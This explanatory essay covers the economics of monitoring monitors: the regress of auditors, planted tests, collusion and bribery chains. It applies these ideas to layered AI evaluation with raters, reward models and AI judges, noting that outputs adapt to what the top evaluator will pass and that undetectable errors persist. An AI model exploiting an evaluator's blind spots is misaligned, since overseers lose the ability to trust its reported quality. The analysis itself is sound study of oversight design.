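# Monitoring the monitor: what organizations and institutions teach about layered evaluation of AI

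## What is the problem of monitoring the monitor?

The problem of monitoring the monitor is how to be sure that someone who checks other people's work has actually checked it. Anyone who relies on an inspector, an auditor or a supervisor faces this problem, whether in accounting, in policing, at airports or, more recently, in the evaluation of AI systems. The economist David Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) opens with an example. Ann, who owns a restaurant, hires Bob to check the till against the bills every night and report any discrepancy. She is too busy to count the money herself, so she has to take Bob's word for how much was in the till and for whether he counted it at all.

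Ann can't get Bob to count the till by paying him for results, as a shop pays its sales staff on commission. Commission works because the shop can count the sales, but Bob's result is only a report ("it matches" or "it doesn't"), and he can make either report without counting. If Ann pays a bonus for one of the two reports, he will make that report every night. A flat wage removes his reason to lie, since both reports earn the same, but it also leaves him no reason to count.

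No cleverer schedule of this kind will help, and a line of algebra shows why. Let Ann pay *m* when Bob reports a mismatch and *n* when he reports a match, and let *c* be what an evening's counting costs him in time and trouble. A Bob who skips the count names whichever report pays better and collects the larger of *m* and *n*. A Bob who counts and tells the truth collects *m* on some nights and *n* on others, so on average he gets no more than the larger of the two, and he bears *c* as well. Skipping wins by at least *c*, whatever numbers Ann picks. (The two bonuses and the flat wage are the cases *m* > *n*, *m* < *n* and *m* = *n*, and there are no others.)

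Some economists had recommended the flat wage for evaluators whose judgements nobody else can verify, because a person who earns the same from either report may as well give the true one. Rahman points out that they all assumed looking was free, and that their contract fails if looking has any cost *c*, however small. Ann needs some knowledge of the right answer that does not come from Bob. In Rahman's remedy, she gets it by secretly taking money from the till on some nights.

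All this assumes that Bob cares only about money and avoiding effort. Many real bookkeepers would do the count for a flat wage because it is their job. This only partly reassures Ann, because a conscientious Bob and an idle one can give her the same report.

Idleness like Bob's also spreads to the worker. In Rahman's formal model, a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, can each make an effort, which costs them one unit. If Robinson watches, he learns for certain whether Friday worked. If he rests, he is equally likely to get good or bad news, whatever Friday did. Friday's pay then cannot depend on his work, so he shirks too. The owner cannot solve this by arranging for Friday to always work, because Robinson would then know what he would find and have no reason to watch, and once he stopped watching, Friday would have no reason to work.

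Airport screeners are in Bob's position. Their output is attention, and only they can know whether they are studying the suitcase on the X-ray screen or daydreaming. Rahman sees closely related problems among security guards, regulatory agencies and the police.

### Principals, agents and measures

In economics, Ann is the *principal*, the party that wants a result and relies on others to produce or check it. The waiters and cashiers who handle the customers' money are her *agents*, who do the work and may have aims of their own. The overview *Agency Theory* quotes a standard definition from 1989, in which the principal "delegates work" and the agent "performs that work". Bob is a *monitor*, any person or system that observes an agent and reports to the principal. Auditors and inspectors are monitors, and so are the people and programs that evaluate AI. But Bob also works for Ann, which makes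 him an agent too, so he may also have aims of his own.

*Moral hazard* is the temptation to slack or cheat when one's conduct cannot be seen directly. For example, a driver with full insurance may drive less carefully. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a lay account of the work for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the economics prize, attributes the underlying tension to a conflict of interests combined with conduct that nobody can observe perfectly. Ann's problem would disappear without either one. She could pay Bob a salary without checking on him if he wanted exactly what she wants, or pay him for counting if she could watch him count.

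What Ann wants is for all the money that customers hand over to reach the business. That is her *intended outcome*, the state of the world she is after. What she gets each night is Bob's report, which is a *measure*: the number, report or verdict that stands in for the outcome. The two can drift apart even where everyone reports truthfully. The Nobel Prize account gives the case of teachers whose salaries depend on pupils' test scores, and who may then spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to test. (Campbell's law, the best-known statement of this tendency, holds that heavier use of a measure for decisions brings more corruption of it.)

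Suppose Ann loses faith in Bob and hires Carol to check his tallies. Carol becomes the *top auditor*, the monitor whose verdicts nobody else in the chain reviews. Bob may well count more carefully, but Ann now depends on Carol as she used to depend on Bob, and the algebra above applies unchanged to Carol. If Ann hires Dan to check Carol, Dan becomes the top auditor. This is the *regress of monitors*, the worry that each monitor needs another above it, without end.

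### From Juvenal to the economists

The worry is old and has a Latin tag, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a long Roman poem of the first or second century that attacks women and marriage. When the poet's friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors, the poet answers, "Yes, but who will ward the warders?" and adds that the wife will begin her affairs with them. In a longer version of the passage, the guards keep quiet about her affairs in exchange for sex with her. Scholars still argue over which of these lines Juvenal wrote. Unlike the idle Bob, these guards know exactly what is going on but have been bribed by the person they are guarding.

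In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries before Juvenal, Glaucon takes the opposite view. When Socrates says that the guardians of an ideal city must not get drunk, Glaucon agrees that "it would be absurd that a guardian should need a guard." The economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasted the two writers in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), treating Plato as the optimist who thinks a city can trust its guardians and Juvenal as the cynic.

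This is a little unfair to Plato, because Glaucon's line is an aside about wine, and Plato sets out many precautions a few pages later in the same book. Would-be guardians face tests from childhood on, under hardship, fear and pleasure. They may own only necessities, and others must be free to enter their houses and storerooms. When Glaucon says that the guardians' education has surely been good enough to keep them from turning on the citizens, Socrates declines to affirm it. But nobody in the passage tests the people who set the tests, who are Socrates and his friends as founders of an imaginary city.

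The question reached modern economics in 1972, when Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor inside a firm. They answered, roughly, that the monitor should own the firm. Rahman, who took his title from them, says the later debate left out the hard case, because its models assumed either that everyone could verify what the monitor saw or that seeing it took the monitor no effort. Bob's tally is an example of the hard case, since it takes him effort and nobody else can verify it.

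Hurwicz describes the regress as a series of levels, in which first-level guardians watch the wives, second-level guardians watch the first, and so on. Since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", enforcement looks impossible, though he did not think things were that bad in practice. Economists have not settled the matter, and the answer depends on the assumptions. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and can bribe their neighbours in the chain, and that rewards and punishments are limited. He concludes that the answer to "who guards the guardians?" is "no one".

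### Three ways a monitor fails

Suppose money is disappearing from Ann's restaurant and Bob keeps reporting that all is well. He may not have looked. He may have found the shortage and lied about it, perhaps because the thief gives him a share. Or he may have counted every note and reported honestly, but counting could not detect this kind of theft.

Accountants call a theft of the last kind *skimming*. The Journal of Accountancy's *Asset Misappropriation Subcategories* (2010), a table of the ways employees steal from their employers, distinguishes skimming, the theft of cash before anyone records it, from *cash larceny*, the theft of cash after the business has recorded it. A waiter commits larceny if he writes up a bill for twenty dollars, puts the money in the till and later takes it out again. The till is then twenty dollars short of the bills, and Bob's tally will show it. If the waiter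 instead pockets the twenty dollars without writing a bill, he has skimmed, and Bob's tally won't show the theft because the till still matches the bills. Skimming is Bob's *blind spot*, a kind of fault that a given monitor cannot detect.

Research on auditing already has part of this distinction. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, give as one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality Linda DeAngelo's from 1981: the joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. That separates the auditor who does not find the problem from the one who finds it and keeps quiet. "Discover" still covers two things, though, making the effort and being able to see. Pulled apart, the definition becomes a product of three terms:

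P(Ann learns of a theft) = P(Bob looks) × P(the theft shows, if he looks) × P(he reports it, if it shows)

Suppose Bob counts on nine nights out of ten and reports nine in ten of the shortages he finds. Larceny always shows up in a tally, so Ann hears of it with probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Skimming never shows up, so the middle term is zero and she never hears of it. If a perfect contract made Bob always count and always tell the truth, her chance of hearing about larceny would rise to 100 per cent, but her chance of hearing about skimming would still be zero.

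Idleness and lying are problems of incentive, which better pay, heavier penalties or a second checker can in principle cure. A blind spot is a problem of knowledge, so spending more money helps only if it buys a different kind of check. To catch the skimming waiter, Ann would have to compare the steaks that left the kitchen with the steaks on the bills. Carol will not help if she only recounts the till, because she then has the same blind spot as Bob. Secretly removing money from the till lets Ann test whether Bob counts it, but does not reveal unrecorded sales.

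The two kinds of problem overlap somewhat, because incentives cause some ignorance. Bob might suspect that waiters are skimming and never mention the steaks because counting them would mean more work for him, and an audit firm chooses how much to spend on training its staff. The formula also covers only the faults that a monitor misses, not the ones it invents, as Bob does when Ann pays for mismatches. The distinction still matters to anyone choosing a remedy, but it is hard to apply because a clean report looks the same to Ann whichever of the three failures lies behind it.

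### Layered evaluation of AI

Companies that develop AI systems have built monitoring chains of their own. Human raters compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict which answers the raters would prefer, and then use its scores to train the first. Other models act as AI judges and grade answers against written criteria, while people check samples of the grading. Outside testers examine the finished system and, sometimes, the developer's own tests of it. *Layered evaluation* is any arrangement in which one evaluator assesses another's verdicts. Some of the safeguards come from older institutions. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, people who check image quality occasionally get an image whose quality is already known, which, as Rahman notes, gives them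 a reason to look properly. Bob's failures carry over as well. A rater can click without reading, and a reward model can give a high score to an answer whose error it cannot detect.

One view is that such a chain converges on the intended outcome, because each layer catches some of the errors of the layer below, and with enough layers the final verdict comes close to the truth. The rival view is that the chain converges on the top auditor's blind spots. Everything below the top adapts, through pay, penalties or training, to what the top auditor will pass. Faults that the top auditor can detect become rare, but those it can't detect carry no penalty, so they persist and may multiply as the alternatives close off. In Ann's restaurant, for example, larceny would die out and the waiters would start skimming instead.

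The two results look the same from inside the chain, because both end with a satisfied top auditor. Distinguishing them requires a measurement independent of the chain, such as a count of the steaks. If the first answer is right, that measurement should come closer to the official verdict as the principal adds layers. If the second is right, the verdicts will improve even as steaks continue to disappear.

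## How can a chain of monitors end?

When Ann hires Carol to check Bob, and then Dan to check Carol, she has the same problem with Dan. She can stop hiring once she has a monitor who does the job properly without being monitored. That monitor needs a reason to look and a reason to report truthfully what they find. Several of the ways economists have proposed to end the chain provide one of these reasons and assume the other.

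### Making the monitor the owner

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz came to the question by studying shirking in teams. Suppose two partners run a workshop and split the profit equally. An extra hour's work by either partner brings in $30 and costs that partner $20 in effort. The hour is worth working, but the partner who works it gets only $15, so neither does. They could hire someone to watch them both and pay each according to effort, but then somebody has to make sure that he watches. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the monitor the *residual claimant*, the person who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, so that he would lose his own money if he were lazy.

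In the restaurant, this means Bob buys the business from Ann. He would count the till, since any missing money would be his. But Ann would no longer have a restaurant, and this solution doesn't help a principal who cannot sell, such as a tax office or an airport authority.

Rahman objects that ownership also gives the monitor a new reason to lie. Suppose Robinson owns the firm and has promised Friday a wage for every day he sees Friday working. By evening the work is done, Robinson would have to pay the wage himself, and nobody else knows what he saw. He does best to say that Friday shirked, and he can say so without having watched. Because Friday expects this, he doesn't work.

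The objection assumes that the two will not meet again, since a cheated Friday could retaliate if they did. Most employers see their workers again the next morning, so the objection is weaker for an ordinary shop than for a one-off job. Rahman answers that repeated dealings reduce the temptation to under-report but never quite remove it, as long as people value money today more than money tomorrow.

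Bengt Holmström pointed out in 1982 that an owner may not need a monitor. If everyone can verify what a team has produced, she can pay the whole team when output is good and nobody when it is bad. That would work for the partners in the workshop but not for Bob, because his only output is his report.

### Devices, honest people and voters

Hurwicz collected several ways of stopping the regress. One is to replace the guard with a physical device. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who drives out through the wrong exit, and nobody has to stand there. He also mentions tribes in Washington state that used to leave offenders on an island too far from shore for them to swim back. He ranked such devices as perhaps the least important of his endings. They suit rules about where a car or a person may go, whereas Ann's trouble is with the truth of a report. (Somebody also has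 to keep the spikes in repair.)

Hurwicz put more weight on *intervenors*, his name for guardians who sympathize with the rules and have enough power, money or standing to discourage misconduct among the guardians below them. He was thinking of certain judges, and he believed such people were "rare, but not non-existent". With an intervenor at the top, the chain needs no further level. Hurwicz thought Glaucon was in effect assuming that all guardians are intervenors when he said that a guardian should not need a guard.

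In *Corruption, Tax Evasion and the Laffer Curve*, Sanyal, Gang and Goswami (1996) worked out how many honest auditors a tax system needs when nobody supervises them. Their figures for India are a 20 per cent tax and a 10 per cent fine on hidden income. An honest auditor who finds that a taxpayer has hidden $100 collects $30 in tax and fine. A corrupt auditor takes a $15 bribe instead, because he and the taxpayer split the $30 evenly. Declaring the income would have cost $20, so a cheat who meets a corrupt auditor ends up better off than an honest taxpayer.

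If the government audits everybody and two thirds of the auditors are corrupt, a cheat pays $15 when the auditor is corrupt and $30 when the auditor is honest. That averages $20, the same as an honest taxpayer pays. If more of the auditors are corrupt, cheating is cheaper than honesty however many audits the government orders. In general, for honesty to be cheaper, the corrupt share must stay below 2*f*/(*t* + *f*), where *t* is the tax rate and *f* the fine rate. Sanyal and colleagues compare the Indian threshold of 67 per cent with a 1985 survey suggesting that at least 76 per cent of the government's auditors were corrupt. At 76 per cent, the cheat in this example pays $18.60 on average.

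These honest auditors are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and each affects only the cases assigned to him. One honest person at the top, with the power to dismiss staff, might achieve more than honest auditors who make up a third of the staff. The principal would still have to choose that person, and it is hard to tell an honest candidate from one who only seems honest.

Elections provide a top level that does not depend on anyone's virtue. In Hurwicz's example, the supervisors of corrupt officers are ineffective but elected. The citizens whom the officers are supposed to protect can vote the supervisors out, so the supervisors have reason to make the officers behave. Voters suffer from bad policing themselves and have no motive to pretend otherwise. But like Bob on a flat wage, they have much less reason to investigate, because investigating a police department takes weeks and a single vote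 hardly ever decides an election.

The evidence on elections is mixed. Mishra (2004), in *Corruption*, a review of the economics literature, notes that voters are many principals who find it hard to act together. He cites Roger Myerson's result that some electoral rules can let corrupt politicians win even when voters prefer cleaner ones. He also cites Treisman (2000), who found no significant link between how democratic a country currently is and how corrupt people perceive it to be. Countries with a long history of democracy were perceived as less corrupt, but they also tend to be richer, and Mishra doubts that anyone has separated the two effects.

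Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Every guard is watched, so the chain needs no further guard. But he says only that the circle succeeds "if" watching brings about truthful behaviour, which is the assumption in question. If watching takes effort and all three guards doze, none of them will report the others.

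Hurwicz's last ending relies on ambition. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Some senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to the arrest and prosecution of the corrupt members. The officials were not elected, but many hoped for higher office, and the arrests helped their careers. Hurwicz concludes that self-interest can stop a chain of dishonest guardians after a finite number of steps. That seems right, though it rests on one anecdote. However, a sting helps an official's career only when it catches somebody, so ambition gives officials little reason to do the patient checking that finds nothing wrong. Hurwicz did not claim that any of these endings always works, and he named Prohibition as a law that nobody managed to enforce.

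### Corrupt officers above corrupt officers

Adding a level of monitoring can help even when every monitor takes bribes. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, pointed out that earlier models of bribery had left out a recursion. A policeman who bargains over a bribe with a man he has arrested must consider that someone may catch him taking it, and that he would then have to bargain over a bribe with that person. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, builds on that set-up and derives conditions for deterrence.

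A smuggler stands to gain $300, and a customs officer catches the smuggler half the time. If the officer is honest, any fine above $600 makes smuggling unprofitable on average. A corrupt officer takes a bribe instead, and the two settle on half the fine. Corruption therefore weakens the punishment, but a fine above $1,200 still deters the smuggler. In symbols, with *B* for the gain from the crime, *p* for the chance of capture and *f* for the fine, the condition for deterrence rises from *f* > *B*/*p* to *f* > 2*B*/*p*.

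Now suppose the law caps the fine at $1,000. The smuggler expects to pay a $500 bribe half the time, or $250 on average, so he goes ahead. The government can offer the officer a reward for reporting him, but it has to be more than $1,000, because the smuggler would pay up to that much to avoid the fine.

A second officer reduces the reward needed to make the first one report honestly. Suppose the second officer catches half of the bribes the first one takes, and the penalty for bribe-taking is $1,000. The second officer is corrupt too, and lets the first off for $500. The first officer therefore expects to lose $250 on every bribe he accepts, so he will refuse any bribe smaller than the reward plus $250. The smuggler will not pay more than $1,000, so if the reward is over $750, they cannot agree on a bribe and the first officer reports honestly. The smuggler then faces the full fine half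 the time, an average loss of $500, so he does not smuggle.

Mishra's general condition for honesty is *r* > *f* − *qg*/2, where *r* is the reward, *q* the chance that the second officer catches the first, and *g* the penalty for bribery. Nobody watches the second officer and he never reports anyone, but the bribes he collects act as a tax on the bribes below him. A rival officer at the same level as the first has a similar effect. With these figures and no reward, the first officer's bribe falls from $500 to $375, because a smuggler who has paid him may still meet the rival.

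A chain of monitors can end with a corrupt one and still deter crime, but only if an honest government outside the chain pays the rewards. What the government rewards also matters. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* (1998) proves that if auditors' rewards depend on the tax evasion they detect, no number of levels will keep taxpayers truthful in the long run. A plausible reason is that auditors who earn money from evasion need it to continue. According to *Income tax evasion and bribe chains* (2000), rewards tied to the tax collected can keep taxpayers truthful, and the number of levels then affects only the government's revenue after costs.

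In the smuggling example both officers catch offenders at a fixed rate, so neither is ever idle. When Mishra lets a single officer decide how hard to look, crime never disappears. An officer who lives on rewards and bribes earns nothing in a town without smugglers, so he stops looking and the smugglers come back. In equilibrium the crime rate is 2*E*/(*f* + *r*), where *E* is the cost of looking hard enough to catch every offender. If *E* is $100, the fine $1,000 and the reward zero, one potential smuggler in five smuggles. Doubling the fine halves that rate, but only an infinite fine would bring it to zero.

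Robinson, the monitor, and Friday, the worker, face the same problem, because if Friday always works, Robinson has nothing to find. Rahman's solution is for the owner to arrange some misconduct herself.

### Paying for the right answer to a trick question

On nights when Ann has secretly taken money from the till, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On all other nights, she pays him only if he reports a match. Bob can still report either one without counting, but he no longer knows which report will earn his wage.

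The wage needed to make Bob count depends on *s*, the share of nights on which Ann takes money, and on *c*, which is still what counting costs Bob. If money is missing on fewer than half the nights and Bob doesn't count, he does best to say "match" every time, which earns him the wage except on the nights when money is missing. Counting earns him the wage on those nights too, so it is worthwhile if the wage times *s* is at least *c*. If Ann takes money one night in ten, the wage must be at least ten times the cost of counting.

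She can do this more cheaply by paying different amounts for the two correct answers, a lot for spotting the rare shortage and little for confirming an ordinary night. Rahman's formal contract for Robinson and Friday has this form. The owner asks Friday to work with probability *μ* and to shirk otherwise. Independently, she asks Robinson to watch with probability *σ* and to rest otherwise. Neither knows what she asked the other to do. Each values a day's rest at 1. If she asked Robinson to watch, she pays him 1/*μ* for reporting work when she asked Friday to work, and 1/(1 − *μ*) for reporting shirking when she asked Friday to shirk. She pays Friday 1/*σ* if she asked him to work, she asked Robinson to watch, and Robinson reports that Friday worked. She pays nothing in all other cases.

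With a work probability of 0.9 and a monitoring probability of 0.1, the contract looks like this:

| The owner's secret requests | Share of days | Robinson's pay | Friday's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson watches, Friday works | 9% | $1.11 if he reports work | $10 if Robinson reports work |
| Robinson watches, Friday shirks | 1% | $10 if he reports shirking | nothing |
| Robinson rests, Friday works | 81% | nothing | nothing |
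| Robinson rests, Friday shirks | 9% | nothing | nothing |

Suppose Robinson has had orders to watch. He can obey, or he can rest and guess:

- If he watches and reports what he sees, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 + 1 = 2.
- If he rests and reports work, he expects 1 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2, where the first 1 is the value of the rest.
- If he rests and reports shirking, he expects 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

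Each guess is worth 1 on average. Watching lets the monitor win both bets, and the second win is worth exactly as much to him as the rest he gives up. Friday is also indifferent between working and resting when the owner asks him to work. He has a one in ten chance of earning $10, which is worth 1 to him, the same as a day of idleness.

Obedience is therefore only weakly best, because Robinson expects the same payoff whether or not he obeys. The owner can break the tie cheaply by raising every payment by a tenth. Robinson then expects 2.2 from watching and 2.1 from guessing, and Friday expects 1.1 from working and 1 from shirking.

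The size of individual payments is a harder problem. If the owner wants Friday to work 99 days in 100, Robinson's payment for spotting planted shirking is $100. At 999 days in 1,000, it is $1,000. Friday's payment likewise grows as Robinson watches less often. The average cost stays modest, since Robinson still expects only $2 on a day when he watches, but the owner must be able to pay the large sum when it falls due. If she can never pay more than $50 at once, under this contract she must ask Friday to shirk at least one day in fifty.

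Rahman calls an outcome *virtually enforceable* if an owner can come as close to it as she likes. The outcome in which Friday always works and Robinson always rests is virtually enforceable, but the owner can never reach it exactly. If payments are capped, she cannot even get arbitrarily close.

The contract also works less well when real misconduct is common. Robinson is paid for matching the owner's request, so he gets nothing for accurately reporting that Friday shirked on a day when he should have worked. He would still report it, because he cannot tell Friday's own idleness from idleness the owner requested. But if Friday disobeyed on one working day in ten, watching would earn Robinson 1.9 under the original payments, while resting would still earn him 2. Bob has a similar problem if a waiter robs the till on a night when Ann has left it alone, because he loses his wage if he reports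 the shortage. The problem never arises in Rahman's model, because Friday obeys. A real owner would do better to score her monitor only on cases she is sure about.

### Where the regress stops

Robinson has to watch Friday, and the owner has to check Robinson with trick questions, but no further check is needed for the subtler ways Robinson might cut corners. Rahman proves, for any finite number of people and actions, that the workers' deviations must be detectable but the monitor's deviations from monitoring need not be.

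A *deviation* is any departure from what the owner asked for. It is *detectable* if it would change the odds of the reports she receives under at least one way the others could behave. Resting and always reporting "work" is detectable because, although it goes unnoticed on ordinary days, it produces the wrong report on a day of planted shirking.

Suppose Ann tells Bob to count the notes by hand, and he weighs them on a scale instead. If the scale gives the right answer whatever is in the till, his reports will be the same as if he had counted, so no trick question will expose him. But Ann can let this pass, because weighing catches every shortage that counting would have caught, and a thief gains nothing from the change.

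Bob may find an even easier method that Ann cannot tell from weighing, but by the same argument, that method also catches the thieves. Since he has only finitely many methods, he must eventually reach one with no undetectable alternative he would prefer. The trick questions deal with any detectable shortcut from there. So the owner checks the part of the monitor's conduct that can affect the reports, and nobody has to check the rest.

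Rahman also gives an example in which the workers' half of the condition fails. Friday can now play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to anyone watching, so no contract will get him to work. Watching takes Robinson no effort in this version, and everyone can see what he sees, so the failure doesn't come from laziness or lying on his part.

The owner might cheat as well. After Robinson has reported, she could avoid paying him by pretending she had asked Friday for the opposite. Rahman mostly avoids this problem by assuming her requests can be verified. He also sketches a version with a second worker, Saturday, in which she has no reason to cheat. She usually asks both men to work, but occasionally asks one, chosen at random, to shirk. Robinson pays the workers. If he misreports one man, he owes the other a penalty, and if he misreports both, he owes each of them a very large one. All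 the money passes between Robinson and the workers, so the chain ends with an owner who neither gains nor loses by telling the truth about her requests.

### The option of watching

Rahman's scheme requires somebody to watch at least some of the time. Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, argue that for some teams, just having the option to watch is enough.

Two workers share a project that succeeds only if both finish their tasks. A worker who makes an effort always finishes, and one who shirks finishes half the time. Effort costs $1, and each worker earns $2.10 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. A worker whose partner works can expect $1.10 from working and $1.05 from shirking, so he works. If his partner shirks, he can expect 5 cents from working and about 53 cents from shirking, so he shirks too. Both outcomes are stable, and the owner cannot be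 sure which she will get. She could remove the doubt by paying one worker more than $4, enough to make him work whatever his partner does. The partner would then need only a little over $2, but the total wage bill would rise from $4.20 to more than $6.

Park and Song keep the wages the same and add a bonus for proving that the other worker shirked, payable only if the project succeeds. Suppose the bonus is $20, and checking costs 10 cents and proves shirking half the time it occurs. A worker who suspects his partner of shirking does best to work and check, because the bonus depends on success. He expects $4.95 if he does both and about $2.93 if he checks but shirks. A worker who trusts his partner does best to work without checking. Shirking is never the best choice, and both workers know this, so both work, neither checks, and the owner never pays the bonus.

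The bonus must be paid only after a success. If it were also paid after a failure, a worker who expected his partner to shirk could do nothing all day and still collect it by informing on him. The colleagues, rather than the owner, must also have the power to look. An owner who could watch but never did would have no effect on anyone, so she would have to put in the effort of watching.

This ending is attractive because it needs no separate monitor. But it requires that the owner can see whether the project succeeded and that nobody can fake the evidence of shirking, and Ann has neither. If she had both, Bob's kind of problem would mostly be gone already. Park and Song present their result as a challenge to the view that discipline requires actual monitoring. They seem to be right about teams with a visible product, but their result does not help with a monitor whose only product is an opinion.

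### Planted tests and what they miss

A *planted test* is a case whose right answer the principal already knows, used to check the monitor. Ann's missing money and the day Friday is told to shirk are both examples. Rahman found such tests in many institutions. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening in the United States, superimposes images of bombs on screeners' displays and sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols, and have filed made-up complaints with the office that enforces wage law to see whether its staff followed up. The images of known quality on Mechanical Turk are also planted tests.

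Police forces run what they call *integrity tests*. Internal investigators dropped wallets full of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the money inside. They left cash in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers accused of stealing. They also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for a fee. In New York, honest officers joined corrupt groups as informants. There were few of them, but nobody could be sure who they were, and the criminologist Lawrence Sherman thought this uncertainty may itself have deterred some corruption.

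These cases show that planted tests are common, but not how well they work. Rahman cites them for their design and gives no figures on bomb detection or police theft afterwards. Most also differ from his contract because they threaten those who fail with disgrace or arrest but offer no large prize to those who pass. The incentive is still similar, since a screener who knows that the next suitcase may contain a planted bomb has a reason to look at it.

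Planted tests also make lying risky. Suppose a thief has promised Bob a share for keeping quiet. When Bob finds the till short, he cannot tell whether the thief took the money or Ann did, and if it was Ann, silence will cost him his wage. (The thief can spoil this by telling him which shortages are which, just as Friday could spoil Robinson's test by passing on the owner's request.)

The tests help much less with ignorance, because the principal can only plant faults she knows how to plant. Say Ann takes $20 from the till on twenty nights and Bob reports nineteen of the shortages. She has learned that he catches about 95 per cent of thefts of recorded cash, but nothing about whether he would catch skimming, where cash is stolen before it is recorded. Bob could score perfectly on her tests for years while skimming went on.

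If Ann has already thought of skimming, she can plant a case of it too. She could send a friend to pay cash for a steak and have a trusted waiter keep the money. Bob would fail this test however carefully he counted and whatever bonus he was offered, but Ann would learn that her tally misses skimmed cash. Planted tests can uncover a monitor's blind spot when the person setting the test does not share it. Companies hire friendly hackers to break into their networks for a similar reason. But a fault that neither the tester nor the monitor has imagined will not be in the test. The same limit applies to the answers of known quality that a developer might slip in to check an AI judge.

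A planted fault must also resemble the real one closely enough that the monitor can find it only by doing the real job. Rahman remarks that the owner could avoid losing output to planted shirking by asking Friday, the worker, to change the colour of his socks instead. This works in Rahman's model because watching Friday reveals everything about him at once. A real monitor would soon learn to check only the socks and ignore the work.

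Even realistic planted faults draw a monitor's attention towards faults of the same kind. If Bob's wage depends on finding shortages in the till, he has good reason to get better at that, but none to spend an evening comparing the kitchen's steaks with the bills. A *back-check*, a second and independent measurement of something the monitor has already measured, partly avoids this problem because it tests the monitor on a real case, such as a factory's actual emissions in the Indian state of Gujarat. But as with Carol, a second count of the till would still miss the skimming.

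## What if the monitor and the monitored collude?

The customs officer in Mishra's example turned the smuggler in only if the government's reward was larger than any bribe the smuggler could pay. Taking the bribe would be *collusion*, an understanding between monitor and agent to mislead the principal. The economist Jean Tirole began the modern study of collusion in 1986 with a model of a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the agent. The model shows what the principal must pay to keep the supervisor honest and what she may give up to pay less.

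### The price of a report

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) sets out Tirole's model step by step. The agent knows whether his job is easy or hard and the principal doesn't, so the agent can slack off on an easy job and blame the conditions. To prevent this, the principal has to pay him extra whenever the job is easy.

A tiling job has much the same structure. Ann wants 100 tiles laid in the restaurant kitchen. Each tile costs the contractor $3 to lay if the floor underneath is sound and $4 if it is rotten, and only he can tell which. Ann has to offer $400, because he would otherwise refuse the job when the floor is rotten. When the floor is sound, he makes a $100 profit.

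Ann now hires a surveyor. On 30 per cent of jobs he finds proof that the floor is sound, and she pays the contractor only $300. On the rest he finds nothing. The proof is *hard evidence*, meaning he can hide it but cannot forge it. If he is honest, he saves Ann $30 a job on average.

If the surveyor earns a flat fee, though, he loses nothing by hiding the proof and the contractor gains $100, so the two can hide it and share the gain. To prevent this, Ann must pay the surveyor at least as much for each proof as the contractor's bribe would be worth to him. Tirole assumed that bribes lose no value when they change hands, so the reward would have to be $100. But if the contractor has to pay in favours instead of cash, $100 of his money may buy something worth only $60 to the surveyor, and a $60 reward is enough. Ann pays it on 30 per cent of jobs, so it costs her $18 a job on average. She still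 saves $12 a job, so a surveyor can be worth hiring even if he would take a bribe.

Suppose hiding the evidence is worth *G* to the agent, a share *k* of a side payment's value reaches the supervisor, and the chance of finding evidence is *p*. The reward must then be at least *kG*, which costs *pkG* on average.

Ann may even get the $18 back by cutting the surveyor's fee by that amount, which leaves his average income unchanged. In Tirole's model, collusion costs the principal nothing if the supervisor doesn't mind an irregular income. Most people do mind, so Ann has to pay extra for the uncertainty.

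Ann's other option is to reduce what the contractor gains by lying. When he calls a sound floor rotten, he makes a dollar of profit on every tile he lays. If she orders only 50 tiles when he says the floor is rotten, the lie earns him $50, and the surveyor's reward can fall to $30. If he admits that the floor is sound, she pays him $350 for the full 100 tiles, so he has no reason to lie. But when the floor really is rotten, she gets only half a floor. Tirole's principal makes the same sacrifice when she weakens the agent's incentives. She gets less work out of him so that he has less to bribe the supervisor with.

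### Blunt rules

If keeping supervisors honest costs too much, an organization may stop asking for their opinions. In an early draft of the theory, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) gives the example of a foreman who knows that a worker has a good reason to be absent but has no authority to excuse him. The rule wastes the foreman's knowledge, but it also means workers have nothing to gain by currying favour with him. Employers may likewise give a supervisor a fixed number of promotions to hand out, so he cannot recommend everybody, though he can still favour his friends.

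Tirole also thought that organizations would keep relationships between supervisors and their subordinates short. He pointed to the French state's mobile civil servants, to consulting firms and to anonymous referees at academic journals. The drawback is that newcomers know less about the people they are judging.

Tirole called much of his evidence casual. Some of it came from the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers. That fits the theory. But rules also protect workers from a supervisor's whims, as Tirole acknowledged, so an organization with many rules may not have adopted them out of fear of collusion.

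### Sending in a second auditor

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) consider an internal auditor who costs nothing but may collude with the manager. They add a second layer of checking by an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. They show that the best contract may involve using the external auditor at random.

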